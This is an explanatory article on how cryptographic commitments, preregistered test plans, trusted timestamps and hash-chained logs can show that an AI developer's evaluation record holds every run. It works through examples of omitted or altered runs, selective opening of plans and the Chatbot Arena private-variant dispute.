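# Cryptographic commitments and append-only logs for proving that an AI evaluation record is complete

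## What it means for an evaluation record to be complete

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it answers chemistry questions correctly or can break into a computer network. The companies that build the most capable models run many of these tests themselves and cite the results when they argue that a model is safe to release. People outside the company see only the results the company chooses to show them. Cryptographic commitments and append-only logs are techniques that could narrow this gap. A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it, so that the publisher cannot change the data later without detection. An append-only log is a list that can grow but lets outsiders detect any change to an older entry.

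Readers can't tell from a published score how many attempts were made to get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders can rarely judge from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. It proposes independent auditors with access to non-public material, and grades audits in four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

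### Runs, records and how a run goes missing

The developer runs the evaluations and keeps the record. The verifier is an outside party that checks the record, such as an auditor, a government institute, an insurer or a large customer.

An evaluation record is complete if it contains every run within a stated scope. A run is one execution of a model on an evaluation task or task set, from the first model call until it finishes or stops early, whether or not anyone scores it. The entry for a run would normally identify the model and tasks and include the settings, transcript and any score.

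Suppose a developer has a safety rule that it will not release a model that solves eight or more of 20 hacking tasks. An engineer tries the new model on the tasks from her own machine, using a script that bypasses the company's logging system. The model solves 11, and she tells no one. This is a failure of capture, meaning that the run took place but never entered the record.

Suppose instead that her script did write to the logging system, but a colleague repeated the test on Monday, got six successes, and overwrote Friday's result by saving the new one under the same file name. That is a failure of retention, and it doesn't require bad intent, since a storage policy that deletes old files every 30 days would have the same effect. If the company keeps both files but sends the verifier only Monday's, capture and retention have succeeded but disclosure has failed.

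A run that somebody deleted or withheld was once in a record, so a trace of that record taken at the right moment can reveal that the run is missing. The Friday run bypassed the logging system and left no such trace, so a verifier has to look for it outside the developer's files.

### Completeness, accuracy and occurrence

A record can contain every run and still be wrong about all of them. An entry that lists 6 solved tasks when the model solved 11 is an error of accuracy, and an entry for a run that never took place is an error of occurrence.

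Financial auditors have long worked with these distinctions. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), lists occurrence and completeness as separate claims that managers make when they present accounts. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened, and completeness means that everything that belongs in the accounts is there. The standard also directs auditors to consider whether a check tests for overstatement or understatement, which is the part useful for AI. An auditor who suspects invented sales can pick an entry from the books and ask for the delivery note. An unrecorded debt has no entry to pick, so the auditor has to trace from an outside source into the record.

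A developer under pressure would want to report fewer successes on dangerous tasks, much as a company might want to report fewer debts, so the natural way to cheat is to omit them. It also matters whether the recorded runs actually happened, because invented runs can mislead a verifier who averages over runs. For example, if the real run had 11 successes in 20 attempts, adding four invented runs of 20 attempts with five successes each would lower the pooled rate from 55% to 31%.

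The PCAOB also requires auditors who rely on information a company produced to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over both. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, and does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence by themselves. By that standard, a verifier of AI evaluations who receives a folder of results and an assurance that it holds everything has done very little to verify that the record is complete.

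### Hard cases for the definition of a run

The record has to include every run, "whether or not it finished", because a developer free to leave out crashed runs could stop any run that was going badly and call it a crash. Suppose that the process dies after 12 of the 20 tasks, with seven successes so far, and that an eighth would breach the limit. If the model's true success rate is 40%, the chance of at least one more success in the remaining eight tasks is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, so the run would almost certainly have breached the limit. The record therefore has to contain this run and the reason it stopped. Completeness does not settle whether the seven successes should count toward a final score.

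Debugging pilots are a harder case. An engineer may run a model on three tasks dozens of times in an afternoon just to check that the test software works, and developers can fairly complain that a record of all these runs is tedious to keep and read. These pilots still count as runs under the definition because each one calls the model on a task, whereas a software test with a dummy model does not. People also use pilots to tune prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance allows evaluators to adjust prompts over successive runs, for example to reduce refusals, but recommends documenting what changed in every iteration, why, and how the change affected the results. A reasonable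 compromise is to let developers label runs as pilots and report them separately, provided they apply the label before the run starts, so that they can't relabel a bad result as a pilot after seeing the score.

A resumed run may count as one run or two. Suppose the machine fails at task 12 and the engineer continues from the saved state the next morning. If she changes nothing and the model attempts no task twice, it is sensible to treat this as one interrupted run. If the model gets a second chance at even a few tasks, the continuation is a new run. Since a verifier cannot easily tell these cases apart afterwards, the cautious convention is to log an entry for every start and link each continuation to the entry it continues.

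Near-identical models make it harder to decide which runs belong in a record. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and two checkpoints from the same week may behave almost alike. A test of Tuesday's checkpoint is clearly a run, but whether it belongs in the record for Thursday's checkpoint, which the company releases, depends on what the record claims to cover. The same is true of tests that a contractor runs on its own computers. The definition of a run does not depend on who performs it, but the developer's logging system may never register the contractor's tests, and a company could arrange for its riskiest tests to always happen elsewhere.

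### Scope

These last cases show why the claim "our record is complete" is meaningless without a stated scope. A developer could truthfully call its record complete if the scope were "all runs mentioned in our published report". A more checkable claim would be that the record contains every run of the 20-task hacking set, on any checkpoint from the training effort that began in March, by employees or contractors, between 1 March and 30 April, including pilots and crashed runs. A verifier could refute that claim by finding one such run missing from the record, such as a run on a contractor's machine in April.

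The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to specify what a measurement covers and to acknowledge what it excludes. This request concerns the capability under test, such as skill at graduate-level science questions. A completeness claim also needs to state which runs it covers and which it excludes, and the developer must not be able to change that statement after the scores are known.

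### What one missing run can do

Go back to the rule that a model breaches the limit at eight or more successes in 20 tasks, and suppose that the model's true success rate is 40%. On average it solves exactly eight, so it deserves to fail. If the tasks are independent, the chance that a single run stays under the limit is the chance of seven successes or fewer:

P(X ≤ 7) = Σₖ₌₀⁷ C(20, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.42

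The model passes about 42% of the time by luck alone. Now let the developer run the test five times and report the run with the fewest successes. The report shows a pass unless all five runs breach the limit, which gives

1 − (1 − 0.42)⁵ ≈ 0.93

The reported run happened and its score is accurate, but omitting the other four turns a test that the model fails more often than not into one that it passes 93% of the time. The table extends the calculation to worse models and more attempts.

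| True success rate | One run passes | Best of 5 passes | Best of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 93% | over 99% |
| 50% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 60% | 2% | 10% | 35% |

A model well above the limit is harder to get past the evaluation, but 20 attempts take little effort when each run needs only computer time.

A verifier who sees all five results from the 40% model will find at least one breach about 99% of the time. But a safer model, with a true rate of 25%, also breaches the limit at least once in five runs about 42% of the time. A verifier who failed every model with even one bad run would therefore penalize developers for testing more, and an honest developer could be tempted to drop an unlucky run. A fair reading requires seeing every run and having a rule for combining them that was set before the results were known.

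The figures are calculated as if each task were an independent draw with the same chance of success. Real models tend to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so repeated runs vary less than the formula implies, and picking the best one raises the score by less. A developer can restore some of the variation by changing the prompt or the checkpoint between runs.

### The private tests on Chatbot Arena

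The best-documented case of unpublished results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model, and companies advertise high ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies were entering many unreleased model variants under code names, and that the Arena did not require them to publish the scores.

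The Arena's public data appeared to leave these private contests out, so the researchers collected 5,864 contests from the live site between January and March 2025. They used an automated browser to ask the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. The Arena discards votes from contests in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions should not have affected the rankings. Shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models, the researchers counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard, and 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten. In its abstract for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the extreme case of a provider that tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, in second place.

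The count is approximate. It relies on models' answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. Some of the Arena's own experimental entries identified themselves as OpenAI or Google products. For a few of the Meta variants, the evidence is only one or two replies. The count could also be too low, because the researchers could not attribute 14 other private models to any company and sampled for only three months.

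They also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. As with the 20 tasks, if scores fluctuate at all, the highest of several scores has a higher expected value than a single score.

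How much a company gains is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, and their preprint gives two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The Arena's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily. Their own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrive. They noted that the error margins of the two identical copies overlapped. They denied any favouritism, saying that every company may test as many variants as capacity allows. They wrote that their public policy has set rules for testing unreleased models since March 2024, and that a future version would state explicitly that all companies may test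 several variants. They also promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes if its maker tested more than ten models in parallel.

Some of this is persuasive. New votes on the released model do correct for the luck that got it selected, a correction most in-house evaluations lack, and the 100-point figure looks weak. The overlapping margins are a poorer defence, because picking the higher of two scores that differ only by noise inflates the result. Neither the fresh votes nor the "provisional" label would reveal the other variants' scores. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had already complained that the operators' earlier replies on social media ignored these unpublished scores, which would have shown how well each company was doing at building useful models.

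Several of the researchers also have an interest in the dispute, which they disclosed: they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. LMArena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The researchers say that Cohere had entered no private variants before those used in their experiments.

Much of the disagreement is about scope. The Arena's operators say they have always published results only for publicly available models, and nothing in the study shows that the leaderboard was incomplete by that standard. As a record of every variant tested, however, it lacked more than two dozen entries from one company alone. The Arena had received the votes on those variants but had not disclosed the results. Singh and colleagues asked it to publish every score permanently on submission, including scores for private variants, with no option to retract. They could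 make their case only because the variants were answering strangers on a public website, where outsiders could sample them. Outsiders have no comparable way to sample tests run inside a company.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Most techniques for protecting a record rely on two tools. One is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters for both a one-line note and a terabyte of model weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts with the best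 general method, which is far beyond any computer. Recovering an unknown file from its hash is also impractical, except by guessing the file and checking.

A verifier can receive a file's hash without seeing anything confidential. Suppose the developer sends the hash of a results file in March and the file itself in May. The verifier recomputes the hash, and if anyone has edited a single character in between, the two hashes differ. The hash has to arrive first because if both arrived in May, the developer could have edited the file and then computed a matching hash.

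A hash does not show who produced it, so the developer can add a digital signature. The developer generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. It combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. Forging a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, so a developer that has signed a results file cannot easily disown it later unless it claims that someone stole the key.

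Signing the files in an evaluation record does not show that the record is complete. The developer holds the key, so it can sign a false score as easily as a true one, and it can sign an altered replacement for a file that no outsider has seen. Leaving files out is even easier. If the developer signs the files from all five runs of an evaluation but hands over only the best, the verifier's check still succeeds, because the signature covers only that file. For the verifier to detect the missing files, the developer would have to link all five, so that removing one causes a mismatch with something the verifier already holds.

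## Committing to a test plan before the results exist

A verifier who knows how many runs to expect can notice when some are missing. If the developer planned five runs and hands over one, four are unaccounted for. In science, filing a plan before collecting data is called preregistration, and clinical trial registries have made it routine in medicine.

The simplest way to lock in a test plan is to publish it. Developers may not want to, because a plan can reveal the existence of an unreleased model or the content of tasks about weapons. A commitment lets them lock in the plan now and show it later.

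### Commitments and salts

To commit to a message m, the developer picks a long random string r (the salt), joins the two, and publishes the hash

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means placing one string after the other. To open the commitment, the developer reveals r and m. The verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with C.

A commitment should be binding and hiding. It is binding if the developer can't find a different message, with any salt, that gives the same C. It is hiding if someone who sees only C learns nothing useful about m, so that even if they know m is one of two plans, they can't pick the right one noticeably more than half the time. Binding holds because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash, while hiding depends on the salt and on the hash function's output looking random.

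The salt also needs a fixed length. Otherwise a developer who committed to the salt "7f3" and the message "8 runs" could later claim that the salt was "7f" and the message "38 runs", since both give the string "7f38 runs".

Without a salt, a short plan is easy to guess from its hash. Suppose the developer hashes a single line that gives the task set, the number of runs, the limit and a seed (the number that sets a run's random choices). With 500 plausible run counts, 20 limits and 1,000 common seeds, there are ten million possible lines. A rival with one graphics card can hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches the developer's hash. Adding a secret random 256-bit salt to the line multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶.

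Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, faced the same problem when he proposed publishing only the hashes of the correct answers to exam questions about dangerous subjects. Anyone could find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing both options. His scheme uses the question as the salt, which stops attackers from preparing a single table of hashes that works for every question but doesn't stop guessing, because everybody can read the question. He therefore adds a deliberately slow hash function, which at his example settings takes one processor core about a minute per guess. Ten million guesses would take 19 years on one core but less than a day on 10,000 cores. Bricman can't keep the salt secret because test-takers have to be able to check their answers, but a developer can keep the salt for its test plan secret until it opens the commitment.

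If a developer commits to a document with a single hash, it must reveal the whole document for anyone to check the hash. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how the behaviour of AI coding assistants drifts over long sessions, came with 15 hashed planning documents. The researchers replaced the author line in six of them for anonymous review, and those six copies failed the hash check although nothing of substance had changed. A developer that expects to black out parts of its plan can avoid this by committing to each part separately, with its own salt.

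### Dating a commitment

The verifier also has to know when the developer made the commitment, but many researchers record that date themselves. The plan for the third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was final at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, according to the researchers' repository. They published the plan's hash but disclose that the repository is private and that the time is "not independently timestamped". Readers can check a copy of the plan against the hash, but have to trust the researchers for the date. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a stricter routine, in which software recomputes the hash of each plan whenever someone changes the repository. This catches careless edits, but the repository's owner could still change the plan and the stored hash together, and the dates in Git, the version-control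 system, come from the committer's computer.

To get a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the developer sends a hash of the plan to an outside timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. It never sees the plan, and anyone with its public key can check the token years later. However, the authority could backdate a token as a favour, or a thief could steal its signing key.

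Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a defence against this in 1991, called linked timestamping. Each certificate includes a hash of the one before it, so the service can't slip in a backdated certificate without contradicting certificates that other customers already hold. Surety, the company they founded, printed a summary hash of its records every week in the New York Times, so a forger would have had to alter every library's copy. Today a developer can get a similar effect by anchoring its commitment, which means adding the hash to a public append-only log that many outsiders monitor.

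All of these methods show that a commitment existed by a certain time, but not whether the developer had already run the tests.

### What the plan has to fix

Any choice that the plan leaves open is one the developer can make after seeing the scores.

| Item | What the plan fixes | What the developer could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights, plus the system prompt, tools and sampling settings | Test a weaker checkpoint and report the result for the released model |
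| Tasks | Hash of the task files and the scoring code | Drop tasks that the model solved, or score them again |
| Number of runs | An exact number | Make many runs and report a few |
| Seeds | A rule that gives one seed per run | Try many seeds and keep the favourable ones |
| Stopping rule | The conditions for ending early, if any | Stop at the moment when the average looks good |
| Threshold | The limit and the formula for combining runs | Move the limit, or switch from the worst run to the average |
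| Crashed runs | What counts as a crash, how many retries, and how to score them | Call a bad run a crash |

The stopping rule can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly at the limit, and the developer checks the average after every run. With enough runs, the average is certain to fall below the limit at some point. A developer free to stop at any time can therefore always get a pass by continuing until then.

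Reports often omit the model's settings even after the evaluation has been run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric had no reported temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. For those combinations, readers could not tell whether the developer had kept to a plan that fixed the temperature.

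*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for what language models leave out of clinical answers, shows how much the treatment of failed outputs can matter. Before collecting the main data, the researchers filed their plan on the Open Science Framework, a public research archive. The plan excluded empty outputs and averaged the scores for each scenario. They then scored individual responses instead, and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a high omission score of 4. Under the filed rules, five of the six models satisfied the first hypothesis, and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The researchers also disclose that they used pilot data the plan had excluded and never ran one registered check against physicians' judgments. Readers can weigh these changes because they can compare the analysis with the earlier plan.

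A plan can also be too vague to follow. Before running the test described in *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of dated numbers in Norwegian law, its author had AI agents audit a draft of the plan. They found a wrong answer in the key, an exclusion rule that was only a recommendation, and hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author what they meant. One remedy is to commit to the code as well as the text. *Hard to Fool* (2026), which describes an automated search for trading strategies, records the hash of both the specification and the program that will compute the verdict.

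Even a careful test plan may need to change. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments to its own plan and four defective launches that the researchers halted and redid. A verifier would want each amendment to have its own outside timestamp and to apply only to runs that have not started. Otherwise, researchers could change the rules after seeing the scores and call the change an amendment.

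### A plan with 200 numbered slots

In the earlier example of 20 hacking tasks and a limit of eight successes, suppose the developer commits to a plan of 200 runs, numbered 1 to 200, with one seed each. Under the plan, the model breaches the limit if it averages eight or more successes per run. The developer must hand over an entry for every number, whether the run ended in a score or a crash.

If slot 137 is empty, the verifier sees the gap at once and can ask about it. A developer hiding all the bad runs of a model with a 40% success rate would leave far more gaps. Each run has about a 58% chance of breaching the limit, so around 117 of the 200 slots would be empty. Without the plan, the developer could present the other 83 runs, all of which would show a pass, as the whole evaluation.

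The larger number of runs also makes the verdict fairer. If attempts are independent, 200 runs of 20 tasks give 4,000 attempts, and the measured success rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 43% would almost always breach the limit, while one at 37% almost never would.

A dishonest developer could still fill every slot by repeating each failed run until it passes. With up to five attempts per slot, a model that passes 40% of the time would show a pass in about 184 of the 200 slots, and no number would be missing. Fixed seeds make this harder, because a rerun with the same seed should give nearly the same answers. It is still possible, because large models running on many processors at once often give slightly different answers even with the same seed.

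The developer could also label the 117 bad runs as crashes. To guard against this, the plan can allow one retry with the same seed, require both entries to be kept, and count a second crash as a breach. It could also void the whole evaluation if more than ten slots crash. However, numbering the slots does not reveal a 201st run on a machine that nobody logs.

### Committing to many plans and opening one

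The slots only help if the developer commits to a single plan. Suppose a developer sets its own limit for a test and secretly commits to 15 plans, identical except that the limit ranges from 6 to 20 successes. The model solves 11 tasks. The developer opens the plan with a limit of 12 and announces a pass. The hash matches, the timestamp predates the run, and the other 14 commitments remain unopened. Cryptographers call this selective opening.

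Committing to 15 near-identical plans takes the company almost no extra effort, since it runs the test only once. The salt even helps the company, because it hides the plans as intended and nobody can tell from the hashes how similar they are.

Researchers can have several plans for honest reasons. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* lists five locked plans for three experiments. For two of them, the researchers locked a plan for an initial round and later another for a second round with a changed prompt, and they present the second round as the headline result. If the paper had listed only the three headline plans, their hashes would still have verified.

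The remedy is a single register that numbers every commitment and publishes how many each developer has filed. Each developer must open all its commitments by a deadline, and the verifier treats any left unopened as failures. In the example, the verifier would see 15 commitments and one opened plan, and would ask for the other 14. The register should show the developer's name and the type of evaluation in plain text, so outsiders can tell which commitments belong together.

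The count is reliable only if regulators or customers refuse any result whose plan is not in the register. Otherwise, the developer can keep its spare plans elsewhere or file them through a contractor.

### Running first and committing afterwards

A developer could also run the tests on Monday, write a plan that fits the results on Tuesday, and get a valid timestamp on Wednesday. The timestamp would prove that the plan existed on Wednesday, but not that it existed before the developer ran the tests.

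The *norregel* test is a rare case in which the author published the times in detail. The plan went up on Zenodo, a public research archive, at 16:18:04 UTC on 16 October 2026. The first log with benchmark questions, from a failed pilot attempt, begins at 16:30:54, and the main runs began at 16:45:40. Zenodo recorded the plan's publication time, but the other two times come from the author's own logs. The evidence for when the list of models was fixed is weaker. The author saved the list locally ten seconds before the first log began and published it a day later, after finishing the runs and the analysis. The plan had required publication before any result, and the author lists this as a deviation. There is no reason to doubt this account, but a verifier checking a company with money at stake would need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's clock.

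That evidence can come from public randomness. NIST runs a service, its randomness beacon, that publishes a fresh random number every minute, and drand, a network run by several independent organisations, publishes one every few seconds. Nobody can know these numbers in advance. If a run depends on one of them, it must have taken place after the number appeared. The procedure would go as follows:

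1. The developer commits to a plan that names a future number, such as the first one that the beacon publishes after noon on 3 April, and gets a timestamp before noon.
2. After noon, it takes the number R and computes the seed for each slot i as H(R ‖ i).
3. It carries out the runs with these seeds and gets a timestamp on the hash of the transcripts.

The plan existed before R and the transcripts came after it, so the plan came before the transcripts. The verifier can establish this without relying on the developer's clock. The plan has to specify in advance which number will be used as R, or the developer could try several and keep the one that gave the best scores.

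The random number also has to shape the model's answers, so it should feed into the random choices the model makes while it writes. If the developer only prints the number at the top of a transcript, it can add the number to an old run. Using the number to shuffle the tasks leaves a similar gap, because the developer could shuffle old answers to match. The verifier then needs to check that the answers follow from the number, for example by repeating a few runs on the same model. This is a serious drawback, since it requires access to the model or to hardware that both sides trust.

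Public randomness does not stop a developer from rehearsing the test before writing the plan. The developer can run the test 50 times in private, learn that its model averages nine successes, and then write a plan with a limit of ten. The 200 official runs will be genuine and fresh, but the developer chose the limit already knowing the likely result. Rehearsing helps much less if someone else sets the limit and the random number also picks the tasks from a large pool.

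Some fields naturally produce new, unpredictable data. *Hard to Fool* lets researchers commit to a trading strategy and its test before the relevant market data exist, so they cannot rehearse on those data. The software will not run until the data arrive, and it tests each strategy only once. A hacking test has no such natural supply of unpredictable data, so the developer has to get them from an outside source.

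### Forged predictions and ambiguous files

Everything so far assumes that the commitment is binding. In 2006 John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno showed how a weak hash function would let an attacker publish a hash first and write the "prediction" later. Many hash functions read a file in blocks and carry a running value from one block to the next. The attacker prepares a large collection of running values, with blocks that lead from each one to the same final hash, and publishes that hash. After the event, the attacker writes down what happened and appends different short pieces of filler until the running value matches one in the collection. The attacker then adds the blocks that lead from that value to the published hash. The resulting file begins with a correct prediction, ends in gibberish, and has the published hash.

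For SHA-256 the attack would take roughly 2¹⁷⁰ steps, which makes it impractical, but older functions can be less secure. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger used a PlayStation 3 to make 12 documents that named different winners of the 2008 US presidential election but had the same hash under MD5, which was still widely used. They could have claimed to have predicted whichever of the 12 won. A developer should use SHA-256 or a newer function, and a plan format with no room for filler.

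Even with a strong hash function, a commitment can fail to fix the test plan if two programs read the same file differently. If a plan contains the line "threshold: 0.85" and, further down, "threshold: 0.80", one program may take the first value and another the last, so the developer can open the same commitment as either plan. The same plan can also produce unrelated hashes if the threshold is written as 0.85 in one copy and 0.850 in another. A usable format therefore needs a canonical form, meaning a single permitted sequence of bytes for each plan.

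### PRML

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an attempt at a file format for committing to a test plan before the results exist. C. Öztürk published the first version in 2026. According to the documentation of falsify, the main program for using it, a PRML file has nine required fields: the format version, an identifier for the claim, the creation time, the metric, the comparator (such as "at least"), the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the seed, and the producer. The program puts the file into canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash. A public registry can add an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public log that software developers use for signatures. In sealed mode, the registry publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

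After the run, the user enters the observed result and gets one of three verdicts. In the documentation's example, the plan requires an accuracy of at least 0.85 and the user enters 0.934, which gives PASS. A result below the threshold gives FAIL. If someone has lowered the threshold to 0.80, the hash no longer matches and the verdict is TAMPERED, even though 0.934 meets both thresholds.

The nine fields cover only part of the table above. They don't identify the model or fix the number of runs, a stopping rule or the treatment of crashes. A developer could run the hacking test five times, enter the best result and get a PASS. falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* describes an adapter for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, whose lock also covers the model version. The adapter doesn't address selective opening, and the same page calls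 selective publication a question of conduct that a file format can't settle. Öztürk's list of ideas for a later version includes a total-count field to resist selective disclosure.

Öztürk acknowledges the missing link between plan and run. When the program confirms a timestamp, it also prints the warning "It does not show that the run happened after that time". By early November 2026, falsify had gained commands to mark the start and finish of a run, but its documentation still included the warning. Unless such a command adds a fresh public value to the run, readers must still trust the developer about the order of events.

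It is also unclear how technically sound the format is. Öztürk wrote the program in four languages, and *what writing the same spec in four languages taught me about yaml* reports that each version exposed a fault in the specification. Corrections were still arriving on 15 November 2026. The four versions agree on the published test cases, but this is weak evidence because one person wrote them all. *independent cryptographic review of prml* is Öztürk's September 2026 request for $6,000 to pay an outside reviewer. The reviewer would test whether two programs can produce different bytes for the same plan, and whether one sealed commitment can open as two different plans, which would be a failure of binding. If only $4,500 came in, the sealed commitments would have to wait.

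PRML's adoption since August consists of listings. It has had a registered media type since 3 September and an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools since 14 September, and it appears on the Inspect extensions page. Öztürk cautions that such entries are not endorsements. As of mid-November 2026, nobody had written an independent implementation, and no tool was producing the fields that a software-inventory standard had reserved for PRML. Earlier in the year, Öztürk used the format to publicly predict that at least three outside contributors would join PRML within 14 days, but none did. The funding request lists the risk that the review could go well and still leave the author as the only user.

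### How often evaluators fix criteria in advance

Öztürk cites two figures to argue that PRML is needed. One concerns Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies test their AI applications and publish a case study. Öztürk read the 29 published studies and could recover the rule that separated a good result from a bad one from only three of them. The OECD's description of the programme confirms that tests end in a published report, but it doesn't include a count of thresholds. The figure therefore rests on the judgment of Öztürk, who promotes a product to solve the problem. Öztürk does publish the classification of each document so that others can dispute it.

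The count also covers only whether a company published its threshold, not when the company chose it. A company may have set a threshold months ahead and left it out of the case study, or published one it chose after seeing the results. The programme tests applications built on AI models, not the models themselves, so the figure is little evidence of how the largest developers run their safety tests.

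Reuel and colleagues found no preregistration on file for any of 635 benchmarks, based on a field for preregistration links in their format for describing evaluations. This probably overstates how rare preregistration is. Software fills in most of the format from existing sources, but this field belongs to a small group that the researchers created themselves. The only other field they report from that group depends on voluntary entries and was also empty for every benchmark. The result may therefore partly mean that the software had no source for the links. The field also describes benchmarks, whereas a plan of the kind discussed here belongs to a particular evaluation that uses a benchmark.

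In the same study, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outside parties reported on average 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers reported none.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations likens writing down criteria in advance to preregistration in science. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to non-public material. An auditor inside the company could ask engineers whether they had rehearsed the test before filing the plan, which a hash can't show.

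## How hash chains reveal changes and deletions in a run log

A verifier can learn from a filed test plan how many runs to expect, but the plan doesn't protect the results. The developer may not hand over a run's record until weeks after the run, and in that time anyone with access to the files can edit or delete them. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It is a log in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, as in linked timestamping.

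### A chain of five runs

Let eᵢ be the content of entry i, such as the run's number, the hash of the model weights, the seed, the score and the hash of the transcript. The hash of the entry is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The first entry has no predecessor, so h₀ is a fixed value such as a string of zeros. In a log of five runs, the last hash h₅ depends on e₅ and h₄, h₄ depends on e₄ and h₃, and so on back to the start. The short string h₅ therefore fixes the content and order of the whole log.

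Suppose the developer runs the 20 hacking tasks five times, again with a limit of eight successes on average. The table shows the log, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Run | Successes | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 6 | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | 11 | 7e09 | d3b2 |
| 4 | 9 | d3b2 | 58f6 |
| 5 | 11 | 58f6 | c90e |

The average is 8.4, so the model breaches the limit.

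Changing run 3 from 11 successes to 6 would lower the average to 7.4, a pass. But when the verifier recomputes the hash of entry 3, it will be different, say 1b77 instead of d3b2. The developer could replace the stored hash with 1b77, but entry 4 would still contain d3b2 as the previous hash. Correcting entry 4 changes its own hash and breaks the link to entry 5. To make the chain consistent again, the developer has to recompute the hashes of entries 3, 4 and 5, which changes the last hash from c90e.

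Removing run 3 would lower the average to 7.75. Entry 4 would then follow entry 2, whose hash is 7e09, but would still list d3b2 as the previous hash. The verifier could tell that something was missing between them, but not what it was.

Cutting runs 4 and 5 from the end would lower the average to 7.3, and this time every check would succeed. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that a valid chain remains valid if it is cut short at any point. The shortened log looks exactly like that of a developer who stopped after three runs. A filed plan for five runs would give the verifier a reason to ask for the other two, but a plan that allows early stopping might not.

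### Rebuilding the chain

The developer can also change run 3 without being detected if nobody outside has seen the last hash. The formula contains no secret, so the developer can change the score, recompute every later hash and hand over a chain with no broken links. Nakrani (2026) measured about 39 microseconds per entry for a log of 100,000 entries in *AuditWeave*, a logging tool for AI-assisted work such as auditing. At that speed, a developer could rebuild the whole log in about four seconds.

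An unpublished chain therefore reveals only accidental damage, such as a disk error, and edits by people who can't recompute the chain or don't think to. A colleague who changes one score in a text editor would be caught. *BioFirewall* acknowledges this weakness in its current release, in which the same administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it.

### Publishing the latest hash

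A verifier can detect a shortened or rebuilt log if they received the latest hash before the developer had a reason to change the log. If the developer reported "five entries, latest hash c90e" after run 5, a log that ends at d3b2 after three entries will not match, and neither will a chain rebuilt from altered entries.

Numbering the entries also helps, though less, because the verifier can match them to the slots in the test plan. But a numbered log still looks complete if its last entries are removed, so the verifier also needs the total number of entries from a source outside the log.

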